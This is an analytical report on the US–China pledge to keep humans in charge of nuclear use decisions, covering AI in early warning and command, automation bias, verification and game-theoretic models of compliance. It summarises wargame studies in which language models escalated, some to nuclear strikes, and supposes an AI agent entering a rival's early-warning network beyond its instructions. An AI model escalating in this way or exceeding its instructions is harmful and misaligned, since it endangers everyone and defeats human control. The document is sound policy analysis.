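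Like the Seoul wording, this goes well beyond the Lima sentence. Cotton gave the testimony two months into Trump's second term, so it is the best evidence that the broader American policy survived the change of president. But the administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, and Saalman cannot tell whether the old text still applies. Nothing has explicitly overturned it. Even if it does still apply, it allows AI at every step as long as a person is also involved in that step.

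The American uses that Saalman documented or thinks likely are mostly routine: diagnostics for communications terminals, maintenance of B-52 bombers, management of the warhead stockpile, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories. In December 2024 the Pentagon also announced four pilot projects to try generative AI in 15 areas, from software development to command and control, though it did not present them as nuclear projects. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees potential gains in predictive maintenance and operational planning, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning and that people must keep meaningful control of nuclear decisions. An error in predicting an incoming missile is far more dangerous than one in predicting engine wear, because it could start a war.

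The evidence on China comes from contracts, technical journals and press reports. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the path of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. The army has contracted 4Paradigm, a company that advertises an automated platform for decision-making and modelling. Saalman found no sign of AI in Chinese discussions of submarine-launched missiles.

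None of these projects proves that China uses AI in its nuclear chain. Two experts went further in Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), saying that no public information suggests China has integrated AI into its military at all. That is hard to reconcile with the contracts, although a contract doesn't prove that a system is in service. The Chinese government has said little on the subject. Its 2025 white paper lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities it is building for its nuclear force, but doesn't specify AI's role. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describe both the United States and China as opaque on the subject and blame their competition for it.

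Weapons that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, such as China's DF-26 missile, create a further difficulty. Saalman suggests that AI pattern recognition would help the DF-26 hit moving ships. The Pentagon refers to "human control" for nuclear weapons but only to "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional ones. A State Department advisory board defended the difference in 2023, arguing that "control" implies supervising a weapon until it hits, which modern guided weapons do not allow. Software that picks aim points for a conventional DF-26 would satisfy the Lima sentence. If crews fitted a nuclear warhead to the same missile, the software would become part of a nuclear weapon system, but the sentence would still require only that a person had decided to use the weapon.

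### A false warning

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warning.

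If Petrov had passed the warning on and the Soviet leaders had fired, they would have met the standard of the Lima sentence, because people would have made the decision, even though they based it on a mistake. The same would be true if leaders fired because of a false alarm from an AI system. The sentence requires a human decision but sets no standard for the quality of the information behind it.

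AI could make such errors rarer but also harder to catch. Petrov had a second source to compare with the first. If software merges satellite, radar and other data into a single judgement, the officer at the screen may no longer see that two sensors disagree. Designers could keep the sources separate, but neither government has promised the other that it will do so.

According to War on the Rocks, the US and China came close to war in spring 2026 because of an erroneous intelligence report written with AI. The claim comes from a CNN investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The intelligence report, which circulated through the US military during the war with Iran, claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

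Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, the kind of document commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error.

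The claim is partly supported. Four people described the preparations to CNN, but the remark about almost starting a war came from one unnamed source, and boarding the ship might not have led to war. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. No nuclear forces were involved. The episode is still useful evidence because people made every decision in it. The analyst, the readers of his report and the officers who sent the aircraft all missed the error until shortly before the operation, even though they had far longer than thirty minutes to catch it.

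Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles, and the crews accepted the classification. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later tested the effect on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too readily, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot.

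Several of CNN's sources noticed something similar, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. They thought younger analysts, who are used to these tools, were more likely to trust them without enough questioning. One said such errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence services. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that US agencies have no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. Training and common standards could reduce the problem, and either government could introduce them without the other's consent. But an online experiment with aircraft silhouettes doesn't reproduce the time pressure of a missile attack, and nobody can realistically test how a president would decide under that pressure.

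### A ranked list of options

Suppose the warning is correct and software offers the president three responses, ranked from best to worst, with an estimated death toll for each. If he picks the first, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the Lima sentence. But the ranking reflects somebody's view of what counts as a good outcome, and the president may not know whose view it is.

This is partly an old problem, since presidents have always chosen from options written by military planners, who have their own preferences. But a president can ask a general why he left something out, and the general can answer. A machine-learning system may produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it ranked the options.

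Militaries already use such tools in conventional war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which fuses data and supports decisions, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign that began in February 2026. There is no public evidence that Maven ranks nuclear options. But officers who have used it for months may expect similar support in the next war, including from those who plan nuclear strikes.

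Researchers have tested whether advice from AI would favor escalation or restraint. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to a full nuclear attack. The scenarios included a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. The five models, now of only historical interest, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. All of them showed some tendency to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mostly from GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, which features Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who worked on the project, presents the results more starkly, as a preference for indiscriminate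 firepower in almost all the models.

A more recent test gave a worse result. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way, even when it was losing, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and escalated much further when it knew a deadline was coming. Euronews summarises the preprint as showing that chatbots almost always threatened nuclear use.

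The finding about deadlines is the most relevant to nuclear command, because real advice would also come under a deadline. The other findings need more caution, because twenty-one games is a small number and a model may treat nuclear weapons as pieces in a game when it plays a two-player contest. Payne's set-up also had no human teams for comparison. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did, giving the same fictional US–China crisis to more than a hundred national-security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed but differed in particular actions, and the models were sometimes more aggressive. In all these experiments, the models played the leader. Unless a sceptical president has only ten minutes to read its list, a model that acts as an adviser has less influence than one that plays the leader.

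### Authority handed over in advance

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s so that its forces could retaliate even if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts it worked in stages. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and it would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets that flew over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers had also considered a version without the officers, known as the Dead Hand, but the leadership rejected it.

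Perimeter as built probably satisfies the Lima sentence, since officers in the bunker would have made the final decision. Neither the general secretary nor anyone else with a political mandate would have been among them, but the sentence does not specify which human must be in control. President Dwight Eisenhower also gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency.

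The Dead Hand is a harder case because the government that owned it could argue that a person made the decision when he switched the system on, and that the machine only checked whether his conditions had been met. That defence is weak because the person could be dead by the time the missiles launched, and could not change his mind about an explosion that turned out to be an accident. But the sentence does not mention timing or say whether "control" includes the power to call off an attack.

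China used better wording for this case in a 2021 position paper at the United Nations, quoted by Saalman, which asks states to make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". A Dead Hand would not meet that standard once the people who controlled it were dead. However, the paper covers only "relevant weapon systems", and China has not said whether these include nuclear ones. Neither China nor the United States is known to have a system like Perimeter. A country would be most likely to want one if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike, and Chinese experts have already expressed a related fear about their mobile missiles.

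### An AI attack on the other side's command network

In the fourth case, no one uses a nuclear weapon. One country's AI agent breaks into the other's early-warning network, perhaps because its operators ordered it to, or perhaps because it went beyond its instructions while looking for something else. Screens go dark or show false data. The Lima sentence does not apply because nobody has made a decision about nuclear use.

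Some of the satellites and communication links that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones, so an attacker might disable part of a nuclear system while fighting a conventional war. The country under attack may see this as preparation for a nuclear first strike, with reason, because a rival planning one would want to blind its opponent beforehand. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning and command systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider a nuclear response.

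The Lima sentence helps least in this case. In the other three, it at least ensures that a person decides based on the warning or the list, or sets up the system in advance. Here the first move may involve no human decision, and the person who must respond has minutes to guess whether the other government intended it.

### Red lines and a shared definition

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed remedies in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue also produced an earlier collection, which Sisson introduces in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the new proposals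 and reports that neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Sisson would give only humans the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use independently, as the Lima commitment already implies, and to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

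Their red lines would close much of the gap in the cyber case. A rule that a human must start the attack does not stop an agent from entering a nuclear network after a human has sent it somewhere else. Jiang's ban on autonomous attacks comes closer to covering that, because it applies to what the agent does as well as to who launched it. Neither rule forbids people from deliberately attacking NC3 or deals directly with false warnings or ranked options, which a shared definition of control would have to cover.

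A precise definition of human control would face two objections. First, negotiating it could expose secrets. To agree that software may filter radar tracks but may not combine them into a single assessment, officials would have to discuss how their systems handle radar tracks, and an enemy could use that information to design a better deception. Second, a precise definition could invite evasion. Anything the text did not mention would look permitted, and governments could follow its requirements without exercising real control. For example, if the text required a person to review each warning for at least sixty seconds, a government could comply by having an officer look at a screen for that long without evaluating the warning.

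Vague wording causes its own problems, as the four cases show, and the two governments could answer part of the first objection by describing results instead of equipment. They could say, for example, that no launch order will go out unless an authorised person has given it after the attack began, and that this person can cancel it until the missiles leave. That would exclude a Dead Hand without revealing how any computer works. They could also promise that a leader will always learn which parts of a warning or a list of options came from AI. Such a promise would have helped the officers who received the report on the Chinese ship. A bad-faith government could still evade both promises, since outsiders could not inspect its command posts, but it would have to lie to do so, whereas under the Lima sentence it would not need to.

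According to SIPRI (2025), just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over nuclear use. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on how to define human control or put it into practice. The United States may be reluctant to accept Jiang's term for cyber operations, since its advisers have warned against "human control" for conventional weapons. China has not explained what the term means in the Lima statement.

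## Why compliance cannot be checked, and what could be

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of human control, each would have to take the other's word that it was complying. Verification means gathering evidence good enough to tell whether the other side is keeping a commitment. In nuclear arms control, that evidence has mostly concerned objects. A missile silo takes months to dig, stays in one place and shows up in satellite photographs. Under New START, Russia and the United States also gave each other lists of their missiles, with an identification number for each, and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design.

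American inspectors could tell similar missiles apart without opening their canisters. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked much like it when both were in closed canisters. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so a detector outside the canister picked up a different pattern of neutrons from each. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this equipment with the tools available for AI. Experts from both sides could check a neutron count against an agreed standard. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its output, but their methods are not yet mature enough to give evidence the whole field would accept.

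### What an inspector would look for

Even if China let an American inspector into a command post to read the software, technicians could install a new version in minutes after he left and restore the old one before his next visit. He would also need to know that no other version was running in another bunker, which his hosts could not prove by showing him one compliant computer.

Cryptography could solve part of this. A tamper-resistant chip could compute a digital fingerprint of the software each time the machine starts, and inspectors could compare fingerprints to detect changes. But both governments would have to trust the chip, and inspectors would learn nothing about machines they had never seen. They also could not tell from the fingerprint what the program does. A single setting could determine whether the same software waits for an officer after recommending a launch.

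Even if the inspector could be sure that the program always waits, he could not tell from a log whether an officer who approved its recommendation after forty seconds had weighed the evidence or acted out of habit. He would also have to know what was on the officer's screen, how superiors had trained the officer, and what had happened to colleagues who refused. A better test would be to plant false warnings in exercises and count how often officers rejected them. Either government could run such a test, but the other would have to believe that the officers did not know which warnings were false.

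Governments can judge some promises by a long record of behaviour, such as whether dangerous encounters between warships become less frequent. There is no such record for decisions to use nuclear weapons, because no state has used one in war since 1945, and evidence from the next use would come too late. False warnings are more frequent and would show more about how officers respond to their machines, but governments usually keep them secret.

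A system for handing over launch authority can stay secret from the public for years. The Soviet Union put one, Perimeter, on duty around 1985, and the American public did not know of it until Blair described it in 1993, even though the United States was watching Soviet nuclear forces closely. It is unclear what US intelligence knew before then.

### What the inspected state gives away

Better access would ease some of these problems, but a government that is keeping its promise may still have good reason to refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why with a model of two states. One might secretly arm, while the other watches it and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming too. The suspected state can admit inspectors, or it can stay closed and leave its rival dependent on spies and satellites. Inspectors make cheating easier to detect, but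 they may also see things that would help their own side in a war.

A deal without inspectors works in the model only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates for both sides together, G is what a cheating state gains by succeeding instead of facing punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight the states give to the future. The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

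If the level of detection is too low to deter cheating, the suspected state can raise it by opening up. But above a certain level, the watching state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the lowest level that deters cheating is no higher than the highest level that is safe for the suspected state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

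The model assumes that when a secret effort succeeds, the rival learns of it at once, which is why λ appears inside the brackets. This makes nuclear command look easier to check than it is, because getting automated launch software to work would not reveal it to the rival unless the owner announced it. Without an announcement, the bracketed term would shrink to about τ. With invented values of 30 per cent for λ and 10 per cent for τ, the chance of detecting cheating would fall from 37 per cent to 10 per cent.

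Coe and Vaynman test the argument on historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed its weaknesses, while France would not accept general limits without inspections. The naval powers did limit their battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Its obstruction looked like guilt and contributed to the war in 2003. The Iraqi case is the most relevant to nuclear command, because a government had largely stopped the banned activity and still would not let outsiders confirm it.

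The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how many other military and economic activities depend on the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if many other activities depend on the technology, a closer look also reveals information the agreement doesn't cover.

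| | Few ties to other activities | Many ties to other activities |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: treaties with a wide choice of checks | Warships: limits that intelligence services could check |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel: intrusive inspections that states accepted | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it. Their categories need some adjusting for NC3, which is entirely military. The relevant difference is between software that advises and software that decides, and these are as hard to tell apart as anything in their study. Neither has a distinct size or shape, engineers develop both in the same way, and converting one into the other may take only a change of settings.

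NC3 also shares satellites and links with conventional forces, so a Chinese inspector who learned how a command post merges their data would also learn how to deceive it. An inspector who learned how orders reach the missile crews would know where to cut the route. China would probably be the first to refuse inspections because its force is smaller. Its political system gives it another reason to refuse. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to resist monitoring more strongly because foreigners would learn things there that are already public in an open state. But the United States is also very unlikely to let Chinese officers examine the software at Strategic Command.

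Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should regulate what states do with technologies like AI instead of what they own, and watch for the effects. They accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. The Lima sentence already concerns behaviour, but that behaviour takes place inside a command post, and its most visible effect would be a nuclear explosion. Their advice better suits a ban on AI attacks against command networks, because the victim would have some chance of noticing an intrusion. Even then, it might not find out who was responsible or whether a person had ordered the intrusion.

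### A quiet year and an alarm

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little an analyst can learn from weak monitoring. An American analyst starts out 90 per cent sure that China is keeping its promise. Each year, US intelligence may produce an alarm, such as a defector's report or a suspicious contract. If China is violating the promise, the chance of an alarm is 10 per cent a year. If it is complying, the chance is 2 per cent, because sources make mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the analyst's updated confidence that China is complying.

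| What the analyst sees | Calculation | Belief that China complies |
|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | (0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) | 91% |
| One year with an alarm | (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.10) | 64% |
| Ten quiet years in a row | The first calculation, repeated | 95% |

The quiet year barely changes the analyst's estimate that China is complying, because a cheat would probably have had one too. The alarm lowers the estimate much more, but only to 64 per cent. It would then take 19 quiet years to bring it back to 90. Even that is optimistic, since the calculation assumes that China either complies or cheats throughout, and a new leader or a new computer system could change whether it complies at any time.

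The result would be very different with the kind of monitoring that satellites provide for silos. If a violation set off an alarm 80 per cent of the time and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, one year without an alarm would raise belief in compliance to 98 per cent, and an alarm would lower it to 18 per cent.

When evidence is this weak, people mostly keep the opinions they started with. A more suspicious analyst, who begins at 50 per cent, reaches only 52 after the same quiet year. Similarly, according to Coe and Vaynman, US intelligence relied almost entirely on presumption when it concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence did not count for much. That reasoning is consistent with the table, but it led to the wrong conclusion.

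No calculation can determine whether 91 per cent is good enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

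### Evidence that falls short of verification

Published doctrine is the easiest evidence to collect. It proves little on its own, because a government that intended to cheat could publish whatever it liked, but outsiders can compare it with later texts, budgets and contracts. War on the Rocks argues that departures from shared expectations can serve as an early warning, even if voluntary measures created those expectations. If a future US nuclear posture review dropped the commitment to keep a human in the loop, Beijing would have an important warning without any inspections. Washington has less to compare, because China publishes little about its command system.

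Foreign officers could also watch exercises. European states have long invited one another to observe large manoeuvres, but inviting a rival's officers to a nuclear command exercise would be new, and the hosts could stage a careful human decision. Intelligence services may learn more by listening from outside. If a launch order regularly followed a simulated warning within seconds, nobody could have thought about it. An interval of several minutes would be much weaker evidence that someone had, since software can be set to delay the order.

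Technical exchanges would intrude less. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular meetings at which experts compare how they test AI models and use red teams, groups of testers who try to make a system fail. They have civilian models in mind, but the risks they list include mistaken recommendations that could cause catastrophic harm. Officers on both sides could discuss how they train people to doubt a machine without describing the machine. Camp and Bachman (2025), of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, go further in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They call for an official dialogue on military AI and for more technical experts in unofficial talks, with a role for Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center. Each side would learn from such meetings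 whether the other had thought seriously about the problem, but not whether the other's crews follow the procedures it described.

Spying is probably the best available source of evidence on human control, but it could cause the kind of crisis that human control is supposed to prevent. The most direct way to learn what a command program does is to break into the network that runs it, and the other side could mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

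An insider could report a violation without anyone breaking in. Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes before. Coe and Vaynman note that the world learned about much of Iraq's secret weapons work only because Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But few people know how a nuclear command system works, governments choose them for their loyalty, and telling a foreign power would be a serious crime in either country. An American might go to Congress or a newspaper instead, but a Chinese officer would have no comparable outlet.

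### Checks on training and checks on command software

Research on verifying AI agreements has advanced quickly since 2023, but nearly all of it concerns the large data centres where companies train and run their most powerful models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could after about five years of serious effort. They rate agreements on AI-enabled weapons much lower, as verifiable to a "very limited" extent now and a "limited" extent after the same five years.

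Data centres are easier to check because training a leading model takes a great deal of hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that much of this research borrows from nuclear safeguards and treats advanced chips somewhat like uranium, as a scarce physical input that inspectors can track. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking how a state uses its chips. The chips could keep records of their activity, devices on the cables between them could compare the traffic with the work that the owner has declared, and sensors could check whether the power consumption matches that work. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each of the six could in principle work alone, but engineers have yet to build or test much of the hardware. Until they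 do, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), physical inspections of data centres could often take its place.

Some of these methods also reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each learned the result without seeing the others' data. In theory, one government could test another's software this way and learn only whether it had passed. But Harack warns that the underlying technology, which industry designed to protect commercial secrets, might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that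 both sides would guard.

Daley is more doubtful, and considers it unproven that any monitoring system could prove compliance without letting a rival state infer other things as well. Better analysis makes the problem worse, because a rival could combine harmless-looking records with satellite images and supply-chain data, or store them until it has better tools. The inspected state would then release fewer records, even as the inspecting state asked for more.

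Even if the work on data centres succeeds fully, it will do little to help check compliance in NC3. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, whereas a program that sorts radar tracks could probably run on a single server. The researchers say their methods do not necessarily extend to such small uses. Power sensors would miss them because the power used would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and whistleblowers would be less reliable because few people need to be involved. Chips that record their own activity might still work, but each government would have to let its command posts contain hardware that the other trusted.

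| | Training of large models | Nuclear command software |
|---|---|---|
| What there is to see | Buildings, power lines, thousands of chips | Perhaps one server in a bunker |
| What a violation looks like | A large computation that nobody declared | A change of settings, or an officer who no longer looks |
| People who would know | Hundreds or more | A few with security clearances |
| What inspectors might also learn | Trade secrets and some military uses | How to blind or cut off the nuclear force |

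The two could overlap if a military built its command software on a large commercial model. Checks on training might then reveal that the model existed, but not that an officer had begun to follow its instructions.

A more promising idea is to design systems that are easier to check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a 2024 argument by Hickey, drawn from the INF Treaty, that states should make permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable. For nuclear command, this might mean a mechanical switch that only a person can turn and that no software can bypass. A government could show foreign experts a copy of the switch without revealing its warning software. The switch would not ensure that the person turning it had thought about the decision, and the experts would still have to trust that every missile had one and that no other circuit bypassed it.

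### Whether the promise needs checking

MacCarthy and Schonander give the best reason not to worry that compliance cannot be checked. In their view, each government had its own reasons for thinking it wise to keep humans in control, whatever the other decided, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce the policy. If they are right, the United States would gain little from inspecting China's command posts, because it would keep people in charge of its own weapons whatever it found there.

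States have accepted unverified promises before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. Harack and colleagues attribute this partly to the great powers' belief that secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security, since they thought biological weapons less useful in war than chemical or nuclear ones. But an unverified promise may restrain only one side. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while the United States did not resume its own. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected to Britain in 1989.

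The reply therefore assumes that neither government has much to gain by letting a machine decide. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It found evidence, even among policymakers, that automated launch systems may make nuclear threats more credible or effective. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if the person making it could still back down, whereas a machine might not. A government that automated for this purpose would have to tell its enemies, which would at least solve the problem of detection. A government that only wanted to make sure it could retaliate after its leaders were killed could keep the system secret, as the Soviet Union did.

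It also assumes that one side's violation would not tempt the other to follow. That may be true of a system that can only retaliate. It is less likely if automation let one country launch several minutes faster, because the other would fear losing its missiles before it could launch them. Even without proof, a plausible rumour might be enough for its generals to argue for automation of their own, and neither government could disprove such a rumour without opening its command posts to inspection.

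Finally, each government has to know what its own forces are doing. A president may believe that people remain in control while contractors add one tool after another and busy officers stop questioning their output. A government's own auditors, with the right clearances, could discover this by running the test with planted false warnings on their own crews, and they would have much better access than a rival's inspectors.

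## Why a state might keep a promise that nobody can check

Neither government can inspect the other's command posts, so each will keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons only as long as it has its own reasons to. Those reasons must outweigh whatever it could gain by letting a machine decide.

### An existing policy or a real sacrifice

A state may gain nothing by breaking such a promise. A machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake would endanger its owner as much as anyone else, and political leaders rarely want to hand over their greatest power. Both governments may therefore prefer human control whatever the other does, as MacCarthy and Schonander believe, in which case the promise only announces existing policy. Bessent seemed to take a similar view of the Shenzhen understanding. According to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), a report for The Epoch Times, he told CNBC that the AI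 race and the understanding on military AI were "two very different" matters. According to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), he also described a "very robust discussion" on containing the growth of nuclear weapons, which suggests at least some shared fear of nuclear war.

Delegation might also bring a military advantage, such as a faster launch or a more believable threat. The two governments would then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to cheat and automate regardless of what it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation.

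Many real situations probably lie in between. A government may not want to automate first but feel that it must if its rival does. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 3, automating alone at 2.5, mutual automation at 1, and being the only one to hold back at 0. It should then hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other side is doing the same. The imaginary analyst whose confidence in China fell from 90 to 64 per cent after one alarm would be just below that threshold. A promise can be useful here even without verification, because neither side wants to break it and the main danger is a false rumour.

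### How much detection is enough

Even if cheating brings an advantage, a government may hold back for fear of losing the other side's cooperation. Suppose both governments choose each year between restraint and cheating. Let R be a government's yearly payoff when both show restraint, T its yearly payoff while it cheats undetected, and P its yearly payoff after cooperation has collapsed. Let d be the weight it gives next year relative to this year, and q the chance that the other side detects cheating in a given year. Detection ends cooperation for good.

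A government that keeps its promise receives R every year, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

A cheat receives T this year. If the other side finds out, the cheat receives P in every later year. If not, it faces the same situation again next year. The value V of cheating until detected is therefore

V = T + d[q·P / (1 − d) + (1 − q)·V].

Solving for V and comparing it with R / (1 − d) shows that restraint pays when

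d·q·(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)·(T − R).

The left side represents the risk of losing cooperation, and the right side represents the yearly gain from cheating. If T is no greater than R, the government gains nothing from cheating, so the right side is zero or negative and the condition holds even when q is zero.

Suppose T is 4, R is 3 and P is 1, which are invented numbers. The table shows the lowest yearly chance of detection that makes restraint worthwhile, first for these values and then with one change at a time.

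| | Patient government (d = 0.9) | Impatient government (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 | 6% | 33% |
| Cheating pays more (T = 6) | 17% | 100% |
| Collapse hurts more (P = −1) | 3% | 17% |
| A false alarm ends cooperation in 2% of honest years | 9% | 36% |

The 6 per cent in the first row is surprisingly low, since at that rate a cheat would go undetected for 18 years on average. It is still enough to deter cheating because the government gains only 1 a year by cheating but loses 2 in every year after the commitment collapses.

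The weak monitoring imagined earlier, with a 10 per cent yearly chance of an alarm about a real violation, can meet this standard only if the other government believes the alarm and responds. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give the example of the Washington Naval Treaty, which the main naval powers signed in 1922. It let them convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, yet two American carriers came to nearly 36,000. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to those it knew or suspected. If a government would do nothing about a violation its spies detected, q is effectively zero.

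### Short horizons and the pressure for speed

A government with d at 0.9 is in effect looking about ten years ahead. At 0.6, it is looking two and a half years ahead, slightly more than Trump had left in office when he met Xi in Shenzhen. A leader who cares only about his own term will not worry much about cooperation collapsing under his successor, so the required chance of detection rises from 6 per cent when d is 0.9 to 33 per cent when it is 0.6.

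However, a short horizon also makes automation less attractive. Rebuilding a nuclear command system takes years, so the president who approved it would pay for the work, while a later president would get most of the advantage. The formula leaves out this delay because it assumes that cheating brings an advantage from the first year. An impatient leader is probably more likely to let automation increase gradually than to order a secret launch system.

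Military pressure for speed raises T, especially for a country that plans to launch on warning. With T at 6, an impatient government would keep its promise only if the other side was certain to catch a violation. Conventional forces already show some of that pressure. Frudd reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans in September 2026 for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. On the day Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Neither statement was about nuclear launch, but officers who expect to lose conventional battles by waiting for a human to decide may begin to see the same delay in nuclear command as a weakness.

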